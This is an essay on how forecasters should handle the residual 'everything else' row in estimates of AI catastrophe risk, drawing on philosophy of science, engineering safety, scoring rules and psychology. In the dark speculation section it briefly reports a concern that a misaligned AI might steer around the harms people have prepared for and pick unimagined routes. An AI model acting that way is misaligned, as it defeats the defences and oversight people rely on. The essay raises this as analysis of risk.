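Barnard answered that conditional probabilities are not comparable when their conditions differ. He imagined testing two pennies, considering a different set of alternatives for each, and concluding both times that the penny had a one-third chance of being fair. He saw no reason to act the same way in both cases. Lindley would have bet at 2 to 1 on either, but Barnard said this made sense only if one knew that the condition held. I. J. Good then proposed a conditional bet, which is void if the condition fails. Barnard agreed that such a bet was possible,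 but said it wasn't what they were aiming at.

Barnard's argument is the stronger one for AI forecasts. Two forecasters might each report a 6% risk on the condition that nothing outside their lists happens, one with a list of five pathways and the other with fifteen. The same figure probably implies a different total risk for each. And a government deciding how much food to store can't call off its decision if the catastrophe turns out to be an unlisted one.

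### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

Salmon's way round the catch-all was to stop asking how probable a theory is and to ask how it compares with its stated rivals. If you divide one revised probability by another, the denominators cancel, and C disappears:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) P(E | H₁) / [P(H₂) P(E | H₂)]

In the accident example, the listed pathways are about a fifth as probable as no catastrophe in every row of the table, whatever the forecaster assumes about the unlisted ones. She can also say which of her five pathways is most likely, and by what factor, without choosing r. These ratios may be all she needs to divide a budget among measures aimed at particular pathways. But they don't determine the total risk, or how much of the budget should go to general measures, such as food stores, that would help in a catastrophe of any origin. Rowbottom similarly objects that a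 scientific theory's lead over its stated rivals has no obvious connection with its being close to the truth.

A related shortcut is to leave out any alternative with a tiny probability. In *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show how badly this can go wrong, using an imaginary urn of 10¹⁵ balls filled according to a series of coin tosses. With a probability of about a half, every ball has an A on it except one, which has a Z. With a probability of about a quarter, every ball has a B except for a single Z, and so on through the alphabet. All the balls are Zs only under the last theory, which has a probability of about 1 in 67 million.

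If you draw one ball and it is a Z, the full calculation lowers the probability of the A theory from a half to about 1 in 30 million. (The paper's figure is ten times as high, apparently because of a slip.) Someone who had dropped the three least likely theories at the start would still put that probability at a half, because all the remaining theories make a Z equally improbable.

The same thing can happen with a theory that nobody has thought worth proposing. Before the first satellites, nobody would have listed a tetrahedral Earth as a possibility. But Fitelson and Thomason calculate that if every photograph from space had shown one, confidence in a round Earth should have fallen from 99.9999% to about 0.1%.

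They conclude that you can ignore improbable or unknown theories in two situations. Either you are certain that no unknown theory would make the evidence very probable, or at least one of the theories you kept makes it reasonably probable. An uneventful year meets the second condition, because a forecaster expects one if no catastrophe is coming. A bizarre event may meet neither condition. Suppose r is only 0.1%, and something happens that had a 10% chance if an unlisted catastrophe is under way, but a one-in-a-million chance if a listed one is, or if none is. The residual then jumps to 99%. A forecaster can therefore neglect a small residual for as long as events don't surprise her.

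### How good people are at thinking of alternatives

The prior for the catch-all depends partly on how much to trust people's ability to come up with the right hypothesis. Shimony trusted it a good deal. In his "tempered personalism", probabilities are personal degrees of belief, subject to a "tempering condition". This condition requires a seriously proposed hypothesis to start with a high enough probability that the investigation could lead to its acceptance.

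In *Vindication*, Shimony defends the condition against the philosopher Paul Teller, who had objected that whether serious proposals are closer to the truth than ideas nobody has proposed is a question of fact, which pure argument can't settle. Shimony partly concedes the point, and now suggests counting a proposal as serious if it comes out of circumstances that have favoured good guesses in the past. But he still prefers serious proposals to "unsuggested" ones, because scientists who refused to would be doubting that inquiry can succeed at all, and would gain nothing by it.

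This preference depends on a record of good guesses. Physics has such a record, but nobody has been able to check a list of AI catastrophe pathways against an AI catastrophe. Shimony also confined his probabilities to the hypotheses within a single investigation. That may suit a physicist choosing between two theories, but it doesn't suit a forecaster estimating how likely any catastrophe of a given size is, because her estimate has to cover pathways she hasn't listed.

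In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford drew the gloomier conclusion that today's fundamental scientific theories probably have plausible rivals that nobody has conceived. He based this on past scientists, including nineteenth-century students of heredity, who believed they had eliminated every plausible rival to their theory. Later scientists came to prefer theories that those earlier scientists had never thought of.

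Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* states this inference in terms of probability. If some unconceived theory is at least as plausible as the best stated one, then the catch-all must be at least as probable as that best theory. Even if scientists eliminate every other rival, the best theory's probability can't rise above about one half. The same reasoning gives the forecaster a minimum for her residual. If she believes that some unlisted pathway, even one she can't describe, is as likely as her most likely listed one, which she puts at 2.5%, then r is at least 2.5% and the total is at least 8.5%.

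But Ruhmkorff doubts that Stanford has shown such theories to exist. The historical cases show that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, but not that any exist in a particular field today. It is also unclear how far failures in the old science of heredity bear on modern genetics, and they bear even less on AI. Ruhmkorff tentatively favours "voluntarism", the view that a scientist may reasonably give the catch-all either a high or a low probability. Voluntarism can still forbid the values 0 and 1 and require a vague range instead of an exact figure. One argument for it is that scientists may work better if they believe their theories. That argument doesn't apply to forecasting, where readers want accuracy, but the permission to use a range doesn't depend on it.

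Rowbottom thinks that the challenge works without any prediction from past failures. Anyone who assigns probabilities can be asked to justify assuming that they would hold up if all the missing alternatives were visible. New hypotheses can also change what people take the evidence to be. In Rowbottom's invented example, archaeologists in 1850 find an ancient people's murals of ducks and conclude that ducks were sacred. A few years later, the remains of an unknown animal, the rabbit, are dug up, and an archaeologist realises that the murals show rabbits. Similarly, a forecaster might record an accident as a failed attack on a power grid, then interpret it differently once somebody describes a sixth pathway. This is a strong reason to distrust a residual of zero, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide how far above zero the residual should be.

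### Evidence about something nobody has described

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) gives the fullest defence of the catch-all. As de Canson reconstructs it, the usual argument against the catch-all is that we don't know what a catch-all proposition means, so we can't tell how it relates to the evidence. We therefore have no basis for giving it a probability, the argument goes, and should avoid any method that needs one.

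The weak step is inferring that we have no evidence about the proposition because we don't know what it says. Suppose someone is given a wrapped book and has heard of novels and poetry collections but not of short stories. If they know that the friend who gave it loves experimental writing, they can infer that it is probably neither a novel nor poetry, without knowing what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect today's to fail. De Canson adds that the difficulty is a matter of degree, and that ordinary hypotheses are often just as hard to assess. The recipient may find it much harder to judge whether the book is more likely to be a novel or poetry than to judge whether it is neither.

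The forecaster may believe that such accidents are a sign of careless developers, and that carelessness makes every kind of catastrophe more likely. In that case, the accident was at least as likely if an unlisted catastrophe was coming as if none was, so its probability given an unlisted catastrophe is at least 10%. That narrows the revised residual to between 1.8% and about 15%, which is still a wide range, but its lower end is ten times as high as before.

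Searching for alternatives and finding none is also evidence. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that, under fairly weak assumptions, failing to find a rival to a theory makes the theory more likely to fit all past and future observations, because the failure suggests that few rivals exist. They warn that it may also suggest that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. So if many people spent years looking for new AI pathways and found none, the forecaster should lower r, though not by much if such pathways are hard to imagine. In 2020 people were still finding new pathways, since most of the scenarios in that year's survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett were fairly new.

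De Canson also argues that the standard theory of rational belief doesn't let a forecaster leave the residual without a probability. Under that theory, anyone who gives probabilities to statements must also give them to the statements' denials and combinations. The forecaster has a probability for "a listed pathway leads to a catastrophe by the end of 2040". If she also has one for "AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2040", then r is the difference between them, whether or not she writes it down. She can avoid having a residual only by declining to estimate the total.

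None of this gives her a value for r. Knowing the friend's taste justifies "probably something else" but not "63%". For cases like this, de Canson suggests exploring imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a set of values instead of one. Wenmackers and Romeijn, who reject de Canson's orthodox approach, would give the catch-all an indefinite probability or none at all. Most of the philosophical objections therefore apply to an exact figure but still allow a rough range.

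### Whether a blank means zero

The meaning of a blank row depends on what the forecaster says about the other five. If she calls 6% the total risk, she has set r to zero. Bayes' theorem can never raise a zero, since zero times any likelihood is still zero, so no accident could change her mind. She would also face Bartlett's objection as soon as somebody named a sixth pathway. Forecasting contests that use the logarithmic score give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

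She can avoid the zero by saying "6%, provided that nothing outside my list happens", which is Lindley's solution and has the drawbacks that Barnard described. She can also say "at least 6%". That is consistent and honest, but it allows r to be anything from 0% to 94%, and she almost certainly knows more than that.

### The claim that no probability exists

The engineers Wortman and Kee (2022) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* that the residual has no usable probability. They represent what engineers know at a given time as a collection of events that grows as engineers learn more. An undiscovered way of failing is not in the collection. They infer that its probability given present knowledge is "not well defined", so only a clairvoyant could put a number on it.

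The inference is mistaken. If an event lies outside the collection, present knowledge doesn't settle whether it occurs. Tomorrow's coin toss lies outside it too, and its probability today is one half. In standard probability theory, every event in a model has a probability given present knowledge, and Wortman and Kee's own model includes the undiscovered failures. What engineers lack is a way to find out the value, which is a version of Barnard's complaint and again counts against an exact figure. Wortman and Kee even say which way the error runs. They hold that quantitative risk analyses always make protective systems look better than they are, which makes sense only if the missing probability is above zero. (Even so, "always" goes too far, because analysts can also overestimate the failures they do know about.)

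Their practical advice is stronger than their mathematics. On 18 December 1995, an electrical fault shut down a reactor at the South Texas Project, a nuclear power station. Control rods are supposed to drop all the way into the core and stop the reaction, but 3 of the 57 stuck less than three inches from the bottom. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design became prone to buckling after some time in the reactor. The reactor stayed shut down because its designers had given the rods more stopping power than they needed, and this safety margin protected the plant from a fault nobody had thought to list.

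### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole table, not just its last row. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept forecasts of AI extinction as academic work but don't want governments to act on them. They argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a probability can provide that justification only if it has a sound basis.

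They look for that support in three places. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with a record of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if she had a good track record.

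A forecaster's track record is almost no help in judging their forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure. Actual forecasters also disagree enormously, as they did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

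One of their arguments that bears directly on the residual is that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were, so any allowance for this is a guess. That is true of a single model, but people can count how often similar analyses have left out something important. A guess based on that count is better than one based on nothing, though how much better depends on how similar those analyses are to an AI forecast.

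The rest of their case applies to the 2.5% in the top row as much as to r, so it gives no reason to fill in five rows and leave the sixth blank. It doesn't rule out ranges either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates" that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The second requirement lets the low end of the range decide, since it excludes any measure that would be well worth taking at a risk of 5% but wasteful at 0.01%. They defend this imbalance by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, but that is a principle about legitimate government and doesn't help a forecaster estimate r. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a prediction with no more past cases or theory behind it than the forecasts they criticise.

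### When every option has an incomplete list

Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that every alternative to a reactor also has an incomplete list of risks. That is a fair reply to someone who would reject a technology merely because its list is incomplete, but the size of the residual still matters.

Suppose a government can let companies release a new generation of AI systems now or make them wait two years. The listed pathways add up to 6% if it allows the release and 7% if it makes them wait, because a less careful foreign rival might get ahead. On the listed pathways alone, releasing now is safer by one percentage point, and a residual of 2% either way doesn't change that. But if the residual is 4% for releasing now and 1% for waiting, the totals are 10% and 8%, and waiting is safer. The residuals cancel only if they are equal, and nobody can say they are without some idea of their size.

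Even equal residuals don't always cancel, because the options can differ in how well people would cope after a catastrophe. Suppose a government is deciding whether to store food, and the stores would save 100 million lives in any catastrophe of the size in the forecast. Storing food doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe, so r is the same either way. But the expected number of lives saved is 6 million if r is zero and 8 million if r is 2%.

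### A point value, a range or no number

The forecaster has three realistic options for her last row. The figures in the table are again only illustrations.

| Option | What she publishes | What readers can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point value | Residual 2%, total 8% | Calculate expected losses, compare totals, revise with Bayes' theorem | Suggests more knowledge than she has |
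| Range | Residual 0.5% to 6%, total 6.5% to 12% | See which decisions depend on the residual | Can be too wide to settle anything |
| No number | "At least 6%", with advice to build in safety margins and layered defences | Protect themselves against routes that nobody has described | Doesn't say how much protection to buy |

A single figure is the easiest to work with. But the forecaster would struggle to explain why she chose 2% rather than 3%, and readers may forget that the choice was hard to justify.

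A range fits the evidence better than a single number, and it is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a regulator will step in if the total risk is 10% or more, and the listed outcomes add up to 6%. The regulator then only needs to know whether r is at least 4%. If the range for r is 0.5% to 3%, the regulator doesn't need to step in. If it is 0.5% to 6%, the forecaster still needs to find out whether r is at least 4%.

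Kaplan and Garrick would give more than a range. They argue that "a single number is not a big enough concept to communicate risk", and they treat the "other" category like any listed scenario, with a curve showing how probable each possible frequency is. To draw such a curve for the residual, the forecaster would have to judge how likely each value in the range is, as well as where the range starts and ends.

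Ranges have problems too. Someone has to choose the ends, and an upper limit of exactly 6% is no easier to defend than a point value of exactly 2%. A range can also widen greatly after a surprise. If the forecaster starts with 0.5% to 6% and then learns of the accident, whose likelihood given an unlisted outcome could be anywhere from 1% to 90%, her revised residual runs from 0.04% to 34%. To get a useful answer, she would have to narrow the likelihood with the kind of reasoning de Canson recommends.

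The third option follows the engineering practice that Wortman and Kee describe. Designers add safety margins, as they did with the control rods, and several layers of protection ("defence in depth") so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. They also phase in hazardous products. AI equivalents might include releasing systems in stages, keeping a reliable way to shut them down, and storing food and medicine. Measures like these can protect against a danger that nobody has described.

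Safety margins don't remove the need to judge the size of the residual. A reactor's designers can calculate how much stopping power it needs and then add more, but nobody can calculate how much protection a society needs against AI. Somebody still has to decide how much to spend. Suppose two measures cost the same. One lowers the listed risk by one percentage point, and the other halves the unlisted risk, r, and does nothing else. If the aim is to prevent as much risk as possible, the second is the better choice only if r is above 2%. An official who chooses it for that reason is assuming that r is above 2%, even if the forecast leaves that row blank.

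Margins and layered defences are compatible with a published range, and the range helps people decide how much to spend on them. If the forecaster needs a single figure for her arithmetic, she can pick one from the range and print both ends next to it.

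## Extending the list and wording the residual entry

The forecaster could list separately some of the outcomes now covered by her residual row. She already knows about a war over AI chips and a leak from an automated laboratory, so she could give each its own row. If she put the leak at 0.3%, she should subtract those 0.3 points from the residual, though people may not make that adjustment in practice. The residual also covers pathways she hasn't thought of but would recognise if someone described them. Finding those takes a method, and three works from 2025 offer different ones. Suppose she leaves her five rows at 6% while she searches.

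### A taxonomy in place of a parts list

A neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates, so analysts have no parts list to work through. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy instead. Its four top-level categories are capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (the information it has about subjects such as viruses or human psychology), affordances (the tools, access and surroundings available to it) and impact domains (the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm).

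Each category is divided further, through five levels in all, down to individual hazards. The upper three levels are meant to give broad coverage, but the lower two contain only examples. Assessors have to add hazards relevant to the system they are assessing, drawing on catalogues of cyberattacks or records of AI incidents.

Much of the searching consists of changing one thing at a time. In "bottleneck analysis", assessors pick one characteristic, raise it to the highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask which harms become possible. For example, if the characteristic is control over laboratory robots, they would ask what could happen if the system does its work well and if it does it badly. A system that works well could make a pathogen to order, and one that works badly could cause an accidental leak, which the words "on purpose" exclude from the forecaster's second row.

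Assessors also look at characteristics in pairs, since two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A team could review the 1,225 pairs that fifty characteristics would make, but there would also be 19,600 groups of three. For these larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues rely on threats that people have already catalogued or thought up. A danger that needs three unusual things at once is therefore likely to stay in the residual.

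The method can run forwards from a characteristic of the system, as an event tree does, or backwards from a harm, as a fault tree does. Working backwards suits this forecast better, because the harm is fixed and a tenth of humanity could die in only a limited number of ways. Working back from famine, the forecaster soon reaches her fourth row, in which attackers shut down power and food supplies. She might also reach a case that involves no attacker and that none of her rows covers. Most large farms could take their planting and pest-control advice from the same AI model, and an error in it could ruin harvests on several continents in the same two years.

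Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let the categories in their taxonomy overlap, which helps when searching for risks but means she can't simply add up the entries' probabilities. She should use the taxonomy to find candidates and then write her own rows. It is also incomplete, and they recommend "ample buffer" for unknown risks, which amounts to a residual entry.

### Looking for empty cells

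A second way to search is to describe known risks by their general features and see which combinations are missing. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions:

- Intent: somebody means to do harm, or nobody does.
- Competency: the AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful.
- Entity: humans, AI systems or both bring the harm about.
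- Polarity: one agent is responsible, or many agents interact.
- Linearity: causes follow one another directly, or through feedback loops and cascades.
- Reach: the harm stays with those involved, or spills over to outsiders.
- Order: the harm is a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Chin then classifies six commonly discussed risks along these dimensions: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The dimensions allow 192 combinations, and the six risks cover at most 40, even if "variable" counts as every possible value.

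One empty cell is an unintended failure by a single AI system that directly harms its own users. For example, an AI system could design a medicine that billions of people take, and an error in the design could prove fatal years later. The forecaster has no row for that pathway either. She may decide it is too unlikely to need one, since drug trials and staggered approvals make it less likely, but she has now considered it.

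The number of empty cells doesn't show how large the residual is. Many combinations probably correspond to no plausible catastrophe, and an occupied cell can contain more than one pathway. Chin notes that tiny engineered weapons and AI-assisted surveillance by authoritarian states have much the same features as an attack with a biological weapon, though they come about differently. A dimension such as "intended or unintended" is a logical partition, like the premises of "AI Survival Stories", so it covers every case but doesn't describe the individual cases. Chin also illustrates each risk with only one pathway and gives no probabilities.

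### Dark speculation

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want numbers for catastrophic events as well as descriptions. They divide these events into those that people have observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They call the third class *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Events can move from unimagined to imagined and then to observed, but never back, because the model assumes that people record what they imagine and forget nothing.

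The aim is to move events out of the unimagined class faster than history would, by repeating a cycle:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, saying who does what, where and in which order.
2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
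3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of event that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on the next one.

The model for this is a US terrorism insurance programme that sends insurers imaginary attacks to assess. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. But the programme mainly asks insurers to estimate their losses, whereas the AI forecaster has already fixed the size of the harm and needs its probability. The example offers much less support for using imaginary scenarios to estimate probabilities.

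Detail helps underwriters work out the damage, but the chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically nil. Before a story can be listed in a forecast, someone has to widen it into a category, such as "a radioactive bomb in a large city", and estimate that category's probability.

**The loss process.** The mathematics comes from insurance. Total losses up to time t are the sum of the losses from each catastrophe so far:

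X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the size of one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, and the chance of another does not depend on the time since the last one. The average loss per year is the rate (λ) multiplied by the average size (ξ). An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $400 billion contributes $2 billion a year. The forecaster can also convert a rate into a probability for the table. An event that happens once in 5,000 years has about a 0.3% chance of happening in the fourteen years from 2027 to 2040.

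The full model adds a slow trend and random fluctuations to these sudden jumps, but the cycle of stories and estimates covers only the jumps. This is a drawback for anyone worried about pathways like the forecaster's fifth, in which people hand over the economy step by step.

Carpenter and colleagues call their result the "process-knowable risk estimate". It adds up rate times size for every observed and imagined kind of event. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who relies on observed events and picks up only a fraction π of each imagined risk by casual reading or conversation. That analyst's estimate is lower by:

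Σ (1 − πₖ) λₖ ξₖ

The sum runs over all the imagined risks, which k numbers. If the $2 billion risk above is imagined and the analyst picks up a quarter of it, the shortfall is $1.5 billion a year. The analyst also underestimates how much losses can vary, and so how bad a bad year could be. According to a further result, the advantage of organised speculation is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks as casual analysts catch up. (It is also supposed to be greater when they start out knowing less, but the printed formula implies the reverse, apparently because of a slip.)

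### What that result depends on

Most of the result follows from comparing estimates with the speculator's own estimate rather than the true risk, since anyone who counts only part of a sum of positive numbers gets a smaller total. The larger estimate is better only if the underwriters' mistakes about imagined events average out. Carpenter and colleagues assume that they do, so that mistakes make the estimate noisier but not higher or lower overall.

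That is a strong assumption, because underwriters have nothing to check their figures against when an event has never happened. Suppose a vivid story leads them to put a risk at $2 billion a year when it is $0.2 billion. The casual analyst, whose estimate is a quarter of theirs, would put it at $0.5 billion, which is much closer to the true figure.

The proposal addresses this danger, under the name "hyperanxiety", by separating the writers from the underwriters, so that underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a low frequency. This is sensible, and a forecaster could copy it by having one person write pathways and another assign the probabilities. But the calculation that shows an improvement assumes that underwriters become more accurate as the imagined calamity gets larger, and nobody knows whether they would.

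The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although real ones cluster and trigger each other. Carpenter and colleagues think the case for speculation still holds, and they are probably right, since the model can be altered to allow for this. They also raise a more serious problem, which is that a misaligned AI system might avoid the harmful actions people have prepared for and choose ones nobody has imagined. In that case, defending against each listed pathway would shift some of the risk to unlisted ones, and the residual share could rise even as the list gets longer. They suggest keeping some of the stories secret from AI systems, but this would also make the stories harder for human forecasters to use.

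Both analysts' estimates omit the unimagined events, so these events don't affect the comparison, but they still count toward the forecaster's total. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what is left, whereas someone who never tried might assume it was very large.

Even a forecaster who stops searching because the search "isn't finding much any more" is making a rough judgement about the remainder, r. In the model, another round is worthwhile if its benefits outweigh the effort of writing the story and estimating its probability, and those benefits depend heavily on how bad the next unimagined risk is likely to be.

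### Wording the last row

The forecaster also has to say what the residual entry covers. If her first attempt reads "Other AI risks by 2040: 2%", two honest people in 2041 could disagree about whether a particular disaster counts.

| | First attempt | Repaired entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "AI risks" | An event kills at least a tenth of the people alive when it began |
| Role of AI | Not stated | Fewer than a tenth would have died if AI had played no part |
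| Date | "By 2040" | The deaths reach a tenth before 1 January 2041, Coordinated Universal Time |
| Scope | "Other" | The event fits none of the five rows as worded, whether or not anyone had described its route before |
| Mixed cases | Not stated | An event that fits a row belongs in that row, even if something unlisted led up to it |
| Unknown route | Not stated | The event counts towards the total, but nobody scores the split between rows |

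The harm has to be defined as an outcome. If she had defined it as "AI takeover", a disaster without a takeover could never count, and her last row would be nearly empty by definition. The forecast is about AI, so she can't leave out causes entirely, but she can use a test that works for any route to the harm. The test in the table is broad. A war over AI chips would pass it, because without AI there would be nothing to fight over. If that seems too broad, she could require that something an AI system did or produced helped cause the deaths.

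A deadline of "by 2040" could mean the start or the end of that year, and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, advises question writers to use "before" a stated date instead. For a slow catastrophe, the entry must also specify what has to happen before the deadline. If the harvests fail in 2039 but the death toll doesn't reach a tenth until 2042, the event doesn't count under the repaired entry.

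The rule for mixed cases keeps the rows exclusive. Suppose an AI trading system causes a financial collapse, the collapse leads to a crisis between nuclear powers, and a military AI system then starts a nuclear war. The collapse isn't on her list, but the event fits the third row, so it goes there.

The phrase "whether or not anyone had described its route before" settles another common ambiguity by making the row cover everything missing from this particular list, including things that specialists have discussed for years. If the forecaster wants a separate figure for unconceived pathways, she needs a cut-off date and a standard for what counts as a description. Without a standard, the bad harvest advice would count as a conceived pathway because somebody has surely written that AI could disrupt farming, and a vague enough remark would make every pathway count as conceived. She could require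 a text from before the cut-off that describes both what the AI does and how people die as a result.

### What happens when nobody planned for the outcome

Some Metaculus questions have had outcomes that their writers didn't foresee. One was whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by 1 January 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the rules didn't properly cover, and Metaculus left the question unscored. It now "annuls" questions when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't fit them.

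This is fair to the forecasters, who had no chance to predict the odd outcome. But it also makes each forecast conditional, in the way Lindley proposed, on nothing happening outside the question's assumptions. A track record built on such questions leaves out some of the surprises that a residual is supposed to cover.

A question can instead let forecasters assign probability to outcomes it doesn't list. When Metaculus asked how high annualised core inflation in the United States would get in 2021, the scale stopped at 6.5%, but forecasters could put some of their probability above that. Inflation did exceed 6.5%, and the platform scored the question as usual.

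### Scoring the last row

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the logarithmic score, the basis of the platform's scoring. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% gets zero, and anything less gives a negative number. With the listed pathways at 6%, the forecaster's scores would be:

| Residual probability | Score if an unlisted catastrophe happens | Score if no catastrophe happens |
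|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.9 | −0.083 |
| 0.2% | −6.2 | −0.064 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | −0.062 |

Raising the residual from 0.2% to 2% worsens the forecaster's logarithmic score by about 0.02 if nothing happens and improves it by 2.3 if an unlisted catastrophe does. On average, the higher figure scores better if the true probability is above roughly 0.8%. If she believes the probability is 0.5%, she should still write 0.5% rather than pad the last row to be safe. The logarithmic score is "proper", meaning that she gets the best average score by stating what she believes.

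Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, as its guide *How to forecast on Metaculus* explains, so the worst possible logarithmic score is about −6.9 instead of minus infinity. The limit keeps a single mistake from ruining a forecaster's score, but it also prevents anyone who thinks the residual is one in 100,000 from entering that probability.

A single quiet period until 2041 would barely help the forecaster distinguish a good residual from a bad one, because the scores in the right-hand column are almost the same. The forecaster would learn more by writing the same kind of entry for questions about smaller, more frequent harms, such as which type of AI incident will cause the most deaths each year, and checking how often "everything else" is correct.

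### When a new option arrives mid-question

In Metaculus's multiple-choice format, the options must exclude one another and cover every possibility, and each forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%. One such question asks which of several "AI worlds" will come to pass before 2050. Unless the named options already cover every possibility, the question needs a residual entry. (The "Others" menu in Metaculus's announcement of the format lets users select options when there are more than six; it is not a residual entry.) The platform's alternative, a "question group", puts separate questions on one page. Their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so subtracting their sum from 100% doesn't give the probability of an unlisted outcome.

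Metaculus allows options to be added or removed while a multiple-choice question is open, which raises the question of what should happen to existing forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has 2% on "everything else" and the platform adds an option for harvest failure caused by bad AI advice. If her old forecast gives the new option zero, she faces an infinite penalty if that failure happens, even though she had allowed for it under "everything else". If software scales down all her entries to make room, most of the new option's probability comes from "no catastrophe", although the outcome was already part of "everything else".

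The new option should take its probability from the residual. If a forecaster has 2% on "everything else" and thinks harvest failure accounts for 0.5 points of that, she moves 0.5% to the new option and leaves her other probabilities unchanged. A betting market could do something similar automatically by giving everyone who holds a share in "everything else" a share in the new option as well.

Scores need the same care, because Metaculus averages them over time, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. Suppose the new option is added halfway through and harvest failure eventually happens. In the first half, harvest failure fell under "everything else", to which she gave 2%, for a score of −3.9. In the second half, she gave it 0.5% as a separate option, for a score of −5.3. Her average is −4.6, worse than the −3.9 she would have scored if nobody had added the option, even though her beliefs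 never changed. Every forecaster faces the same change, so their ranking can still be fair, but her score isn't comparable with one from a shorter list.

She can avoid this by splitting the score in two. With a total risk of 8% and a residual share of 25%, her score of −3.9 is the sum of −2.5 for the probability of any catastrophe and −1.4 for the route, given that a catastrophe happens. Adding the option lowers only the second part, from −1.4 to −2.8. The first part stays the same however finely anyone divides the list.

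## Why people put the wrong share on "everything else"

Even when the "everything else" row is well worded, the forecaster will probably start with whatever figure feels right. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people fill in such a row. Most of their subjects gave it too small a share when the list left out important causes. But the number of rows also affects the answer, and a short list can make the share too large.

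### A car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

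Two more groups of students saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Their instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Anyone who heeded that warning should have moved the share of the missing branches into the last box. The missing branches were familiar ones, and one of the shortened trees left out the battery. The psychologists later gave the full tree and one shortened tree to professional mechanics.

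| Group | Named branches on the tree | People | Average share on "all other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | All six | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | All six | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the students who saw the full tree. They gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%. The share on "all other problems" should therefore have grown by 39 percentage points when the other three branches were removed, but it grew by about 6.

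Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. The students with the battery, fuel and engine branches answered almost exactly as if the other three did not exist. Deleting those three from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "all other problems". The students' figures were 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%.

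This failure to move enough probability to "all other" is called pruning bias. The experiment measures it as an inconsistency between groups, because the "correct" share comes from the judgements of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. Those judgements could also be wrong.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also rated starting failures from all causes as less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A short list of AI pathways may therefore lower both a forecaster's estimate of the total risk and the share of it she gives to unlisted pathways.

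### Experts do better, but not well

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. On the same shortened tree, they moved 41% of the share they should have moved, and the students moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which understates the difference. Its exact size is unreliable, though, because the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people.

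Later studies also found this bias. In Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found pruning bias among managers. Having the managers think of more causes reduced the bias but did not remove it.

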